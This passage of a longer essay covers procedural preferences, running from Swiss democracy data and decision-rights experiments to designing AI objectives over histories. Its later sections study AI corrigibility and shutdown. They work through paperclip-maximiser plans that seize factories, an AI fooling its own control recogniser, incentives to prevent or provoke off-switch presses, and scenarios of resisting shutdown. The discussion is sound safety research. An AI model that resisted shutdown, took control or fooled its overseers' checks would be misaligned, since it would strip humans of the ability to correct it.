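Citizens were 0.55 points more satisfied than foreigners in cantons with weak rights and 0.80 points more satisfied in cantons with strong rights. The raw estimate of procedural utility is the difference, 0.25 points. In the raw figures, foreigners gained almost nothing from living in a more democratic canton. With income, employment and personal characteristics held constant, foreigners did gain, but citizens gained about three times as much. On this argument, two-thirds of the citizens' gain would be procedural.

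Frey and Stutzer also found that having the right to participate contributed more procedural utility than actual turnout. One would expect this if people value being able to change a decision, even if they never try to. The finding would also fit well with mechanism preservation.

The first step of the argument is weak. Direct democracy brings policy closer to what voters want, and foreigners don't vote. If citizens use referendums to get the schools and taxes they like, they will gain more than foreigners even if nobody cares about procedures. Frey and Stutzer acknowledge that political decisions tend to favour nationals. But their estimate is right only if this favouritism is no greater in cantons with stronger democratic rights, and it could plausibly be greater there.

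In *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008) re-examined the relationship using new data from the Swiss Household Panel, taking account of language and religion. They found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they controlled for language. Participation rights tend to be weaker in the French- and Italian-speaking cantons than in the German-speaking ones. If the language groups also differ in how satisfied they are, or in how they answer questions about satisfaction, the difference will look like an effect of democracy.

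Comparing citizens with foreigners doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Many foreigners bring their own language and habits of answering, so a difference between Swiss language regions would shift citizens' answers more than foreigners' answers. There are also only 26 cantons to compare, however many people are interviewed. In *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011) used a multilevel analysis, which separates differences between cantons from differences between people, and they too concluded that the theory behind the happiness claim is questionable.

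The Swiss figures are therefore weak evidence that voting rights make people happier. People may still value the rights, since a citizen who is no happier for having a vote might refuse to sell it.

### Putting a price on the right to decide

Economists have long known that some people accept lower pay in return for independence. Entrepreneurs, for example, earn less than they could as employees. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) object to treating this difference as the price of autonomy, since it could just as well come from poor measurement or from something missing in the data. The underlying difficulty is that people know their own tastes better than others do, so they often want to decide for themselves only because they expect a better result. An experiment has to remove this practical advantage before it can measure how much people value choosing for its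 own sake.

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) found that participants paid to control their own payoffs more often than they should have if they had wanted only to earn as much as possible, whether gains or losses were at stake. Overconfidence in their own skill couldn't explain this, because the experimenters had asked participants how good they thought they were and allowed for the answers.

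A more ambitious design is that of Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. It has two players, a *principal*, who starts with the right to decide, and an *agent*, who may receive it. The experiment goes like this:

1. The players have a joint project, which comes in two versions. One pays the principal a little more, and the other pays the agent a little more. Whoever holds the decision right picks the version and sets an effort level, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. More effort costs that player more.
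2. The principal names the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the decision right. She does this without knowing what effort the agent has chosen. She also sets her own effort in case she keeps control.
3. Her cut-off is a point of indifference. Keeping control and delegating to an agent who makes exactly that effort should be equally attractive to her.
4. In a later part of the experiment, she puts a price on each of the two gambles that follow from her choices. Nobody mentions principals, agents or delegation, or tells her where the gambles come from.

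One of the ten games shows how the numbers work. The principal receives 220 points if her preferred version succeeds, 190 if the agent's version succeeds and 100 if the project fails. Effort *E* costs $0.01E^2$ points, so an effort of 60 costs 36. Suppose that the principal cares only about her expected payoff. Her best effort is then 60, and the options look like this:

| Option | Payoff if it succeeds | Payoff if it fails | Chance of success | Expected payoff |
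|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep control, effort 60 | 184 | 64 | 60% | 136 |
| Delegate, agent's effort 40 | 190 | 100 | 40% | 136 |
| Delegate, agent's effort 60 | 190 | 100 | 60% | 154 |

If the principal does not value control itself, she should delegate to any agent who makes an effort of at least 40. Suppose she demands at least 60 instead. At that cut-off, she treats an option worth 136 points with control as equal to one worth 154 points without it, so control itself must be worth 18 points to her, or about 13% of what she expects to earn by keeping it.

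Real principals may also dislike risk, or care what the agent earns, and either could move the cut-off. This is why the second part asks for prices. For each gamble, the principal states her *certainty equivalent*, the smallest sure payment she would take in its place. The computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she gets the offer, and otherwise she plays the gamble. An honest answer is her best strategy, because the figure decides only whether she takes the offer and not how large it is. Her attitudes to risk and to the other player's earnings affect these prices just as they affected her cut-off. What remains is the value of control:

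$$\text{value of control} = CE(\text{delegation gamble}) - CE(\text{control gamble})$$

Across 69 principals, the delegation gambles were worth 16.7% more on average than the control gambles. In the average game, 83% of principals valued control positively and 16% negatively. The mean value was positive in all ten games. Doubling the stakes roughly doubled the value, so people were not just paying a small fixed amount to be in charge. In the published version, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) suggest that this value may help explain why managers want power and why some people choose self-employment.

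Players valued control less for its own sake when their interests were further apart, even though that is when control is most useful. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a decision is more pleasant to make if it also benefits the other person. This is a reason to distinguish how useful control is from how much people value it for its own sake, since people may fight hardest for decisions they don't much enjoy making.

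The results also count against several other explanations. Irrational faith in their own luck is unlikely to explain the principals' choices, since 91% of them refused to pay anything to roll the dice themselves. A wish to punish agents who fell short of the cut-off also fits the results poorly. Principals who punished by choosing a low effort would have made the control gamble less valuable, and the gap should then have been largest when the cut-off was low, because only a very lazy agent fails to meet a low demand. Instead, the gap was larger when the cut-off was high.

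The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Comparing the gambles by their expected payoffs instead of the principals' own prices reduces the gap from 16.7% to 7.1%. The owner of the decision right also does more than choose the project: they work for its success and affect another person's income. Someone might value the right for either of those reasons without caring much about choosing as such.

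### Choosing between equally good options

Freundt and colleagues separated the intrinsic value of choice from its usefulness in getting a better result. They first found two options that a participant liked equally, and then asked what the participant would pay to choose between them. If the options are equally good, neither choosing nor having a wise delegate can lead to a better result, so any amount the participant would pay is the intrinsic value of choice.

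Participants chose ten times between two gambles. Gamble A stayed the same throughout, with a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600, for an expected value of 1,350. Gamble B had a 50% chance of 600 points and a 50% chance of a larger amount, *X*. After each choice, a computer picked the next value of *X* to give as much information as possible about the point at which the participant was indifferent between the gambles and how consistently they chose.

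Imagine a participant who prefers A when *X* is 2,290 and B when it is 2,310. She is indifferent at about 2,300. Gamble B then has an expected value of 1,450, so she wants about 100 extra points to make up for its greater risk. Now she learns that either A or this version of B will determine her earnings. She can choose between them herself at a price *p*, or let another participant choose for her at no cost. The other participant receives a fixed payment regardless, so she isn't taking anything away from them by keeping the choice. If *U* is the value she places on either gamble and *d* is what choosing is worth to her, she should keep the choice whenever

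$$U + d - p > U, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad d > p.$$

The value of the gambles cancels out. Suppose that after ten such offers, a participant will pay 180 points but not 190. Her *d* is about 185 points, or 14% of the expected value of gamble A. Prices could also be negative, so that participants received a bonus for choosing. Someone who turns down a bonus of 110 points but accepts one of 130 has a *d* of about −120.

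In two online experiments with 1,422 participants, Freundt and colleagues found that 53.8% were willing to pay to choose, 27.1% were willing to pay not to choose, and 19.1% would pay for neither. The first group would pay 184 points on average and the second 119. Across all participants, the average was 67 points in favour of choosing, or 5% of the gamble's expected value, well below the 16.7% that Bartling and colleagues found. Freundt and colleagues attribute the difference to their design, which isolated a single motive and removed more of the practical benefits of choice.

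The method depends on participants being indifferent between A and B, and their final choices are a good check on this. The 743 participants who had kept the choice and had to make it picked A 49.3% of the time and B 50.7%, and a larger *X* made no difference to how often they picked B. About half of the sample had answered the first set of questions very consistently, which makes their point of indifference very precise. Their average value was slightly higher, at 76 points. For this group, any practical benefit that could remain from small measurement errors was less than 1% of the value of the gambles.

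There are other reasons to be cautious about the results. The median participant valued the choice at only 12 points, less than 1% of what was at stake, so a minority with strong feelings accounts for most of the average. Ten points were worth less than a penny, and few people would put much effort into protecting their autonomy for 7p. A laboratory version with 123 Swiss students and higher stakes gave broadly similar results, with an average of 43 points, although the median was zero. Choosing between two equally liked gambles is also very different from choosing a career, which people may care about because, unlike a gamble, it expresses who they are.

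A minority of participants, more than a quarter, paid to delegate even though they couldn't have been hoping for a better decision. Their wish to have less autonomy is also a process preference, like that of Sen's garden-party guest. Philosophers who defend autonomy tend to discuss people who want more of it.

### Who decides instead

Nearly all of these findings come from comparing deciding for oneself with handing the decision to another person, so it is unclear whether people want to choose or just don't want somebody else to choose for them. Freundt and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 195 participants, in which a coin toss replaced the other person.

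| Who or what decides otherwise | Participants | Pay to choose | Pay neither way | Pay to delegate | Average value of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person, online | 1,422 | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% | 67 points |
| Another person, laboratory | 123 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% | 43 points |
| A coin, online | 195 | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% | 33 points |

The average halved. Among the 97 most consistent participants it fell to 15 points, compared with 76 when the delegate was a person. For a group of that size, 15 points is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Much of the value of choosing therefore seems to come from not being subject to another person's decision. The two experiments also differ in that participants know the odds of a coin but not those of a stranger's choice, though this uncertainty shouldn't matter much to someone who likes both gambles equally.

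With a coin toss, some participants may also simply like or dislike leaving things to chance. Economists have found such tastes before. In a 2017 experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, 29% of people paid to let a random device choose between gambles for them, close to the 27% and 31% who paid to delegate here. Freundt and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how much of the behaviour this explains. It can't easily explain the whole difference between the person and the coin, however, because both leave the choice to something the participant can't predict.

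The coin result conflicts somewhat with other work on motives. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) ran several versions of an experiment in France and Japan to separate the desires for power, self-reliance and independence from others. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. If independence from others doesn't matter, it is hard to see why replacing a person with a coin should halve the value of choosing.

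The tasks may explain the conflict. Decision rights in this line of research usually come with work to do, as in the game with principals and agents, where the owner's own effort makes the project succeed, so a preference for self-reliance can play a role. Choosing between two equally good gambles takes no effort or skill, so a preference for making that choice oneself may be mostly a reluctance to let others interfere. If that is right, "the intrinsic value of choice" covers several different preferences, such as those of summit climbers and voters, and which of them an experiment finds depends on what the decision involves.

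In the experiments by Freundt and colleagues, participants could pay to keep the gamble they received dependent on their own choice. Delegating to a coin removes this dependence as completely as delegating to a person does, yet participants paid half as much to avoid the coin. A mechanism-preservation objective that measures only whether the old mechanism still works would treat the two cases alike. To match these preferences, it would also have to account for what replaces the mechanism.

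Like a coin, an AI agent has no stake of its own in a stranger's gamble, but it selects an option in a way that looks like a decision. People might therefore mind it more or less than a human delegate. Freundt and colleagues note that there is no reason in advance to expect even a simple automated draw to bother people less than a person would. The coin result can't replace the missing comparison between AI and human delegates. Freundt and colleagues' two-step method would suit that comparison well, because it removes the question of whether the AI is a better judge, which otherwise dominates any decision to rely on one.

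The measurements give a rough idea of the trade-off when the AI is a better judge than the user. Suppose that an assistant would pick an option worth 10% more than the user's own choice, which is 135 points in this experiment. Suppose also that users feel about the assistant as they do about a human delegate. Participants who were willing to pay to choose for themselves would pay a median of 136 points, so about half of them, or 27% of everybody, would still rather choose. The rest would do better to hand the decision over. If the assistant's advantage were only 1%, far more people would want to keep the decision. These figures come from very small sums, and the value of control grew with the stakes in the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, so the percentages are a safer guide than the points.

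The variation between people matters at least as much as the average. Compared with delegating to another person, when both options produce equally good results, a rule that leaves every decision to the user is worth 67 points on average, since the gains of those who like choosing outweigh the losses of those who don't. A rule that gives each person the procedure they prefer is worth 0.538 × 184, or about 99 points. Nearly a third of the possible benefit therefore depends on knowing who wants to decide. Standard questionnaires would help little in finding this out, because the prices people would pay were almost unrelated to their scores for desire for control, self-efficacy or sense of autonomy.

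Asking people each time whether they want to decide may not solve the problem, because the experiment observed only people who already faced that question. Freundt and colleagues point out that someone who keeps a choice when offered the chance to delegate might still have been better off if nobody had made the offer and another person had chosen. Declining to hand over a decision can feel different from never having had it. An assistant that asks permission at every step gives its users an extra decision, and some of them would have paid to avoid the original decision.

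## How an objective can represent a process

Suppose a town has decided exactly how it wants its votes counted, and asks an engineer to write that preference into a counting robot's objective. If the objective scores only the final state, it can't distinguish between counting methods that lead to the same state. Scoring the whole history makes that distinction possible, but an objective of this kind can be made to fit any behavior, so saying that the robot has one tells us nothing until we restrict what it can score. Most of the technical work is about finding a useful restriction.

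### Final states and whole histories

The robot has three actions: it can count the ballots, shred them, and announce a winner. To protect secrecy, local law requires shredding before the announcement. Let the state record only whether the ballot box is full and whose name, if any, is on the notice board. The robot has also read the opinion polls, which in this town are always right, so it can name the correct winner without counting anything. Two of its possible histories are:

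- count, shred, announce Ana
- shred, announce Ana

Both end with an empty box and Ana's name on the board. Write a history as $h = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$, where each $s$ is a state and each $a$ an action. A *state utility* looks only at the last entry, while a *history utility* may look at all of them:

$$U(h) = u(s_T) \qquad \text{or} \qquad U(h) = v(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T).$$

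A state utility $u$ cannot favour the honest count, because both histories end in the same state and $u$ assigns that state a single number. A history utility can assign 1 to the first history and 0 to the second. History utilities can also represent every preference that state utilities can, because a state utility is a history utility that ignores everything before the end.

### Any behaviour maximises something

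As with Sen's comprehensive outcomes, the trouble is that histories allow too much. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the point with a very short construction. Take any policy $\pi$ at all, and define

$$v_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would take at that point} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

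An agent that follows $\pi$ gets 1 for certain, and no other policy can do better. The honest robot therefore maximises a history utility, and so does the robot that skips the count. So does a creature that just twitches on the ground, in an example that Grace (2021) discusses. (The word "every" matters. If the utility paid out separately for each matching action, an agent might break with $\pi$ once in order to collect more later.)

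Shah was objecting to the use of coherence arguments about advanced AI. These arguments say that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will waste resources by its own standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, illustrated this in 2017 with a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. After a hundred swaps, the customer has the same pizza and a dollar less. But Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, pointed out that this is a mistake only if the customer cares about pizza. A customer who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth has spent the dollar on something they wanted. Grace makes a similar point about airline passengers, who pay for trips that return them to where they started and don't feel cheated.

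Nobody can tell the two customers apart by watching the trades. So coherence alone doesn't imply that a capable AI will pursue distant goals or grab resources to reach them. The argument also needs the premise that the AI cares mostly about how things turn out later. Defenders of the argument reply that training supplies this premise, because developers reward systems for results and training weeds out those that go round in circles. That reply is reasonable, but it is a claim about how people train AI rather than a theorem about rational choice.

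Designers face the same problem. If an engineer says only that the robot will have "preferences over histories", the town learns nothing about what the robot will do.

### Moral rules as rankings

Moral philosophers have had a very similar dispute about *consequentialising*, the method that turned Nozick's theory of justice into a preference over outcomes by adding who steals, and when, to the description of each outcome. If the method always works, every moral theory is a theory about producing the best consequences. Byrnes gives the simple example of a rule against turning left at this moment. The rule becomes a ranking of histories in which all those where the agent turns left now tie for last and all the others tie for first.

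James Dreier argued in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) that a very wide range of moral rules can be translated into rankings of outcomes if the ranking may differ from one agent to another. For example, "Do not lie, even to prevent five other lies" becomes a ranking for each agent in which one lie of their own is worse than five lies by other people. Douglas Portmore defended such translations in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), arguing that they preserve both ordinary moral rules and the attractive idea that people should bring about whatever they have most reason to want.

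Campbell Brown replied in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that the recipe looks universal only because nobody has said what consequentialism rules out. Brown defines consequentialism by three conditions, one of which requires the same ranking for every agent. Moral theories that break any of these conditions, including the rule about lying, cannot be translated. Consequentialism regains some content because it no longer covers every moral theory.

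A robot that ranks "I forge a tally" last will not forge one, but it may let a clerk do so. If it instead ranks "someone forges a tally" last, it has a reason to act against forgers.

Dreier later worried that describing options finely could make the axioms of decision theory trivial, since behaviour alone could never show that someone's preferences were inconsistent. He proposed asking people how they were distinguishing the options, as one can ask the pizza customer about the waiter. With an AI, engineers may also be able to build the ranking into the system, so they don't have to infer it from behaviour. Byrnes has this in mind when he describes preferences as an ingredient in a planning algorithm.

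### What a reward for each step can express

The ordinary reward function $R(s,a)$ lies between the two kinds of utility. It is *Markov* because it depends only on the present state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such a reward can express. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. Markov rewards can express many tasks of each type, but Abel and colleagues proved that each type also includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists.

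The counting robot has such a task. Suppose that announcing the right winner earns a reward of 100, each count earns a reward of $r$, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. The town wants the robot to count the ballots once. But counting leaves the ballots in the box and returns the robot to its starting state, so if counting was the best action the first time, it is still the best action after the first count.

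Shredding at once and then announcing is worth $0.9 \times 100 = 90$, while counting forever is worth $r + 0.9r + 0.81r + \dots = 10r$. The robot therefore skips the count if $r$ is below 9 and never stops counting if $r$ is above 9. At exactly 9, the robot is indifferent to how often it counts.

| History | Each count pays 5 | Each count pays 9 | Each count pays 15 | Only an announcement after a count pays |
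|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shred, announce | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Count, shred, announce | 86 | 90 | 96 | 81 |
| Count twice, shred, announce | 82.4 | 90 | 101.4 | 72.9 |
| Count for ever | 50 | 90 | 150 | 0 |

In the first three columns, a history with a single count is never the only best one. Changing the reward for shredding or announcing only shifts the threshold at which a different history becomes best. The last column requires a memory of the robot's earlier actions, because the reward for announcing depends on them.

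*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes a more general obstacle, using the task "always go in the same direction". Suppose a walker is on a path round a lake, and always going clockwise and always going anticlockwise are both optimal. Then both directions are optimal at every point on the path, so repeatedly turning round is optimal too, although the task was meant to exclude it. All optimal policies agree on the value of each action in each state, so any mixture of them must also be optimal.

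No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy. This matters for fair procedures, such as a lottery for scarce school places. Letting the reward depend on the whole history does not solve the problem, because a random policy's expected reward is an average over possible histories, which can never be higher than the reward for the best one. Designers can avoid the problem by making "draw lots" one of the actions, so that the history shows whether a draw took place.

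*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains another of the counterexamples by Abel and colleagues. Two policies differ only in what they would do in a state that neither ever reaches, so every reward function gives them the same value. The clerk who keeps forged ballots in case Boris wins follows such a policy if Boris has no chance of winning. The clerk's policy and an honest one then produce identical histories, so even a history utility cannot distinguish them. A history utility can distinguish them if Boris has some chance of winning, because the forgery then appears in some of the possible histories.

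### Giving the reward a memory

The counting task only needs the robot to remember one fact. If the state also records whether a count has taken place, an ordinary reward can pay for an announcement that follows a count and for no other. Researchers do this systematically with *reward machines*, which Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe as a type of finite state machine. Following the definition in *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), one for the counting robot needs:

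1. A labelling function, which turns what happens in the environment into labels such as "count" and "announce".
2. Four machine states: nothing counted yet, counted, announced after a count, and announced without one.
3. A transition rule. The label "count" moves the machine from "nothing counted yet" to "counted", and further counts leave it there. The label "announce" moves it to one of the two final states.
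4. A reward for each machine state, here 100 on reaching "announced after a count" and 0 for the rest.

The environment's state and the machine's state together contain everything the reward depends on. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that this makes the reward Markov again with respect to the pair, so standard learning algorithms work. The robot now does best by counting once, which earns the 81 in the last column of the table.

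*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) argues that tasks whose rewards depend on the past, and so require memory, are typical in practice. For example, a robot delivering mail should earn a reward for arriving at the office only if it has already collected the mail. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) represents this task with a two-state machine.

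Reward machines have finitely many states, so they can follow sequences, loops and conditions but cannot count without limit. No single machine can therefore check for a majority in electorates of every size. With 10,000 voters, the check is possible but inconvenient. A machine can do it with 20,001 states, one for each value of Ana's lead from −10,000 to 10,000.

The labels are a more serious problem. If the robot passes the ballots under a scanner with the lamp switched off, the labelling function may well label this a count, and the machine will give the full reward. An engineer can specify "count" fairly well with sensors and seals, but a labelling function for "the residents decided for themselves" is much harder to write.

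### Scoring plans by concepts

Byrnes's proposal is to let an AI use concepts that it has learned, as people do, and so avoid writing such definitions by hand. The aim is a *corrigible* AI. In Byrnes's narrow sense, that is one that lets people shut it down or change its goals, doesn't disable its off switch, and repairs the switch if it breaks. It also doesn't press the switch itself or talk people into pressing it. His deliberately crude example is a corrigible paperclip maximiser, which does the following for each plan it considers:

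1. It judges how well the plan fits the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe".
2. It judges how well the plan fits the concept "the humans will remain in control".
3. It combines the two scores, for example in a weighted average, and picks the plan with the best total.

The first concept describes a final state, while the word "remain" makes the second cover the whole period of the plan. For example, one plan might keep asking people for permission and score 0.6 for paperclips and 0.9 for control. Another might seize every factory for ten years and then hand everything back, scoring 1.0 for paperclips but only 0.1 for control. With equal weights, the permission plan wins with an average of 0.75 to 0.55. If the second concept were instead "the humans will ultimately wind up in control", both plans would score 0.9 on it, and the takeover plan would win by 0.95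 to 0.75.

The result also depends heavily on the weights. If paperclips count for 90% of the total, the takeover still scores higher, 0.91 to 0.63, even with the word "remain". Byrnes allows for something more complicated than an average, and a minimum score for control would be an obvious choice.

One commenter objected that the contrast between states and histories breaks down because states contain records. If a logbook lists every event as it happens, a preference about how things happen is also a preference about what the logbook will later contain. The commenter argued that the real world is full of such records and that nobody could secretly alter all of them consistently. A fuller description of the counting robot's final state might likewise include its scanner log.

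Byrnes accepted the point in principle and strengthened it. Because the laws of physics are reversible in time, a ranking of complete states at midnight on 1 January 2050 is equivalent to a ranking of histories up to then. But he called this a technicality, because a preference for telling the truth now would become an unfathomable preference about the positions of atoms. He also argued that an AI will hack the logbook if it can, and that a perfect logbook is simply a way of implementing a preference over histories.

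Byrnes's argument is stronger for AI design, because a practical objective would depend on a few chosen records, and an AI could satisfy it by falsifying only those. Still, the objection shows that "final state" is a useful category only when the description of the state omits some information.

Another worry was that the AI would learn to fool whatever part of it recognises "the humans will remain in control". Its planner searches for plans that score well, and fooling the recogniser is one way to get a high score. Byrnes replied with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. Her concept of saving the rainforest is in her own head, and she judges plans by what she understands of them. She would refuse a device that would make her believe she had saved the rainforest, just as most people refuse Nozick's experience machine.

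This is a good reply to one version of the worry, in which the AI plans to deceive its own future judgement. It is less helpful with plans that the recogniser misjudges today. If the recogniser wrongly approves one plan in a million, an AI that compares ten million plans will find about ten of these mistakes, and may well choose whichever of them promises the most paperclips. Byrnes acknowledges a version of this problem, in which Sally and her colleague Ahmed may agree about ordinary cases but disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would save the rainforest. He suggests that an AI could detect when its concepts are breaking down, and then give the plan a lower score or ask a person, but he says this is a hard and open question.

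Byrnes concedes that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control. He regards this as a fact about the world rather than a flaw in the design. An AI that wants humans to flourish is likewise weaker than one free to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to keep its machines from rusting. People invented rocket engines even though they care about more than outcomes, which shows that mixed preferences are compatible with great ability. This doesn't help a careful developer whose rivals build AIs that care only about outcomes, a problem Byrnes treats as mostly outside technical safety research.

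### Coincidence and causation

A different commenter questioned whether histories are the right object. Whether an AI can be turned off depends on what would happen if someone tried, but a history contains only what did happen. Byrnes suggested ranking three histories. In the best, nobody presses the off switch. In the second, someone presses it and the AI turns off, and in the worst, someone presses it and the AI keeps running.

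The commenter answered that an AI with this ranking has an incentive to stop people from pressing the switch, since the best history is one in which nobody does. Reversing the top two places would give it an incentive to make people press. Such a ranking demands only that the press and the shutdown coincide, while people want the press to *cause* the shutdown. The commenter preferred to give utilities to policies, which cover what an AI would do in every case. A history utility is then the special case

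$$u(\pi) = v(d(\pi)),$$

where $d(\pi)$ is the history that results from deploying policy $\pi$.

Byrnes replied that a ranking could also put histories with manipulation near the bottom, but added that the concept he had in mind would involve causality and counterfactuals. By then the two positions were fairly close. Mechanism preservation starts from an objective that refers directly to causal dependence.

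In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes is pessimistic about technical alignment, but less so than Yudkowsky, and lists consequentialist preferences as one of three apparent reasons for the difference. In the exchange *consequentialism and corrigibility*, a critic complained that Byrnes had never made the proposal concrete enough to test. The complaint is fair, because the proposal names two concepts without specifying how to combine them, which leaves most of the AI's behaviour open. The critic also guessed that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, had already tried something very similar and found it harder than it looked.

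Critics have also asked what happens when an AI builds a successor. An AI that wants more people to live has a clear reason to give its successor that goal, but an AI with a rule against committing murder itself has no obvious reason to pass on the rule. Byrnes answers that some preferences are about neither the distant future nor the agent's own acts. For example, an AI can want the world to keep a certain property continuously, such as "the humans will remain in control" or "the votes always decide", and a successor can serve that preference just as well. The earlier rule that made my lie worse than five of yours doesn't have this form, so rankings that differ between agents may be the hardest to preserve.

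### Preferences only between histories of equal length

A much more exact restriction comes from Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. The proposal concerns when an AI gets shut down, and it has two clauses:

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two histories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random. This definition allows patterns of preference that no single utility function can represent. For example, someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. If having no preference meant having equal utility, plain mint and mint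 with chips would both have the same utility as pistachio, and therefore as each other, so the person would not prefer the one with chips.

An agent that chooses at random between histories of different lengths sounds as if it would resist shutdown half the time. Thornley's answer is that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Both allowing and resisting shutdown leave every length possible, and change only the probabilities. Suppose that an agent cares only about paperclips, and that resisting costs it one:

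| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down after one step | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 0 paperclips |
| Shut down after two steps | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the options on the bottom row and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares them at each length separately, and allowing shutdown is better at both. Resisting would only raise the chance of the longer history, and the agent does not prefer longer histories to shorter ones. Similarly, someone who doesn't mind which flavour a wheel picks won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias it. Thornley proves that such an agent never resists when resisting gives a worse result at each length, given some further conditions that he expects competent agents to meet.

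The agent can still be useful. With a few more assumptions, it acts as if it adds up the utility at each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose that it can earn its user \$1 now, or \$3 at the second step if it is still running. Over the two possible lengths, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

The theorem does not cover some cases. An agent might build its factory on top of the off switch because the site is convenient, so Thornley recommends having several switches. An agent might also take successful resistance as evidence of its power. If it expects 10 paperclips after resisting and surviving to the second step, the sums are 10 for resisting and 4 for allowing shutdown, assuming a paperclip counts the same at both lengths. Thornley replies that succeeding with hardly any effort would be even better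 evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would probably fail. This reply seems plausible but is less certain than the proof.

Training such an agent takes care, because ordinary Markov decision processes always have a best policy that involves no randomness. Thornley's method gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing histories of the same length, and prevents it from seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. The method has worked in simple agents, but that is far from showing that it works in the most capable ones. Traders can also exploit some agents with gaps in their preferences, which is a version of the pizza problem. An agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, so that its choices depend on the past. Some philosophers call that irrational, but Thornley's proposal only requires that an agent can choose this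 way.

A major advantage of the proposal is that nobody has to define "control" or "resisting shutdown". The guarantee also holds for almost any preferences between histories of equal length, including a preference for more paperclips. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the same approach could work wherever people want an AI to have preferences within each of several situations but not between them.

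An election seems to be such a case. Among histories in which Ana wins, an AI that runs the town's computers could prefer those that use fewer resources, and likewise among those in which Boris wins, with no preference between the two groups. By the same reasoning as before, it would not use resources to change who wins. But stopping a clerk with a box of forged ballots also uses resources and changes each candidate's chances, so the AI wouldn't do that either. And if skipping the count used the fewest resources, these preferences wouldn't stop the AI from skipping it.

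## Inferring which processes people care about

Designers need to know which processes people care about before they can write an objective that rewards them. People rarely list such preferences, so many researchers try to infer them from behaviour. A person who bakes a loaf by hand every morning may want that particular bread, value the baking, or just have a habit. A household robot should bake the bread itself in the first case, stay out of the kitchen in the second, and perhaps ask in the third.

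### Three explanations for a loaf

Suppose the robot starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third. After the baker acts, the robot applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each probability by how likely the baker's action would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The likelihoods in this table are invented but plausible.

| What the baker does | If the baker wants the bread | If the baker values baking | If it is a habit |
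|---|---|---|---|
| Bakes every morning | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Keeps baking although an identical loaf arrives free | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Turns down a machine that makes an identical loaf | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Takes a lesson in a slower method that makes the same bread | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The first row has the same number throughout, so a thousand mornings of baking leave the robot where it started. The free loaf is more useful. If the baker keeps baking anyway,

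$$P(\text{values baking}) = \frac{\tfrac13 \times 0.9}{\tfrac13 \times 0.1 + \tfrac13 \times 0.9 + \tfrac13 \times 0.8} = 0.5,$$

with 6% left for wanting the bread and 44% for habit. Offering the machine next adds very little, because it tests the same thing. If the baker refuses it, the probabilities are 1% for the bread, 55% for baking and 44% for habit. If the robot offers the lesson instead and the baker takes it, they are 1%, 88% and 11%.

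A lesson that promised better bread would also attract someone who only wants bread, so the loaf has to be identical across the offers. For the same reason, Freundt and colleagues first found two gambles that each participant liked equally. The lesson might also create a love of baking that the person didn't have before, when it was only meant to detect one.

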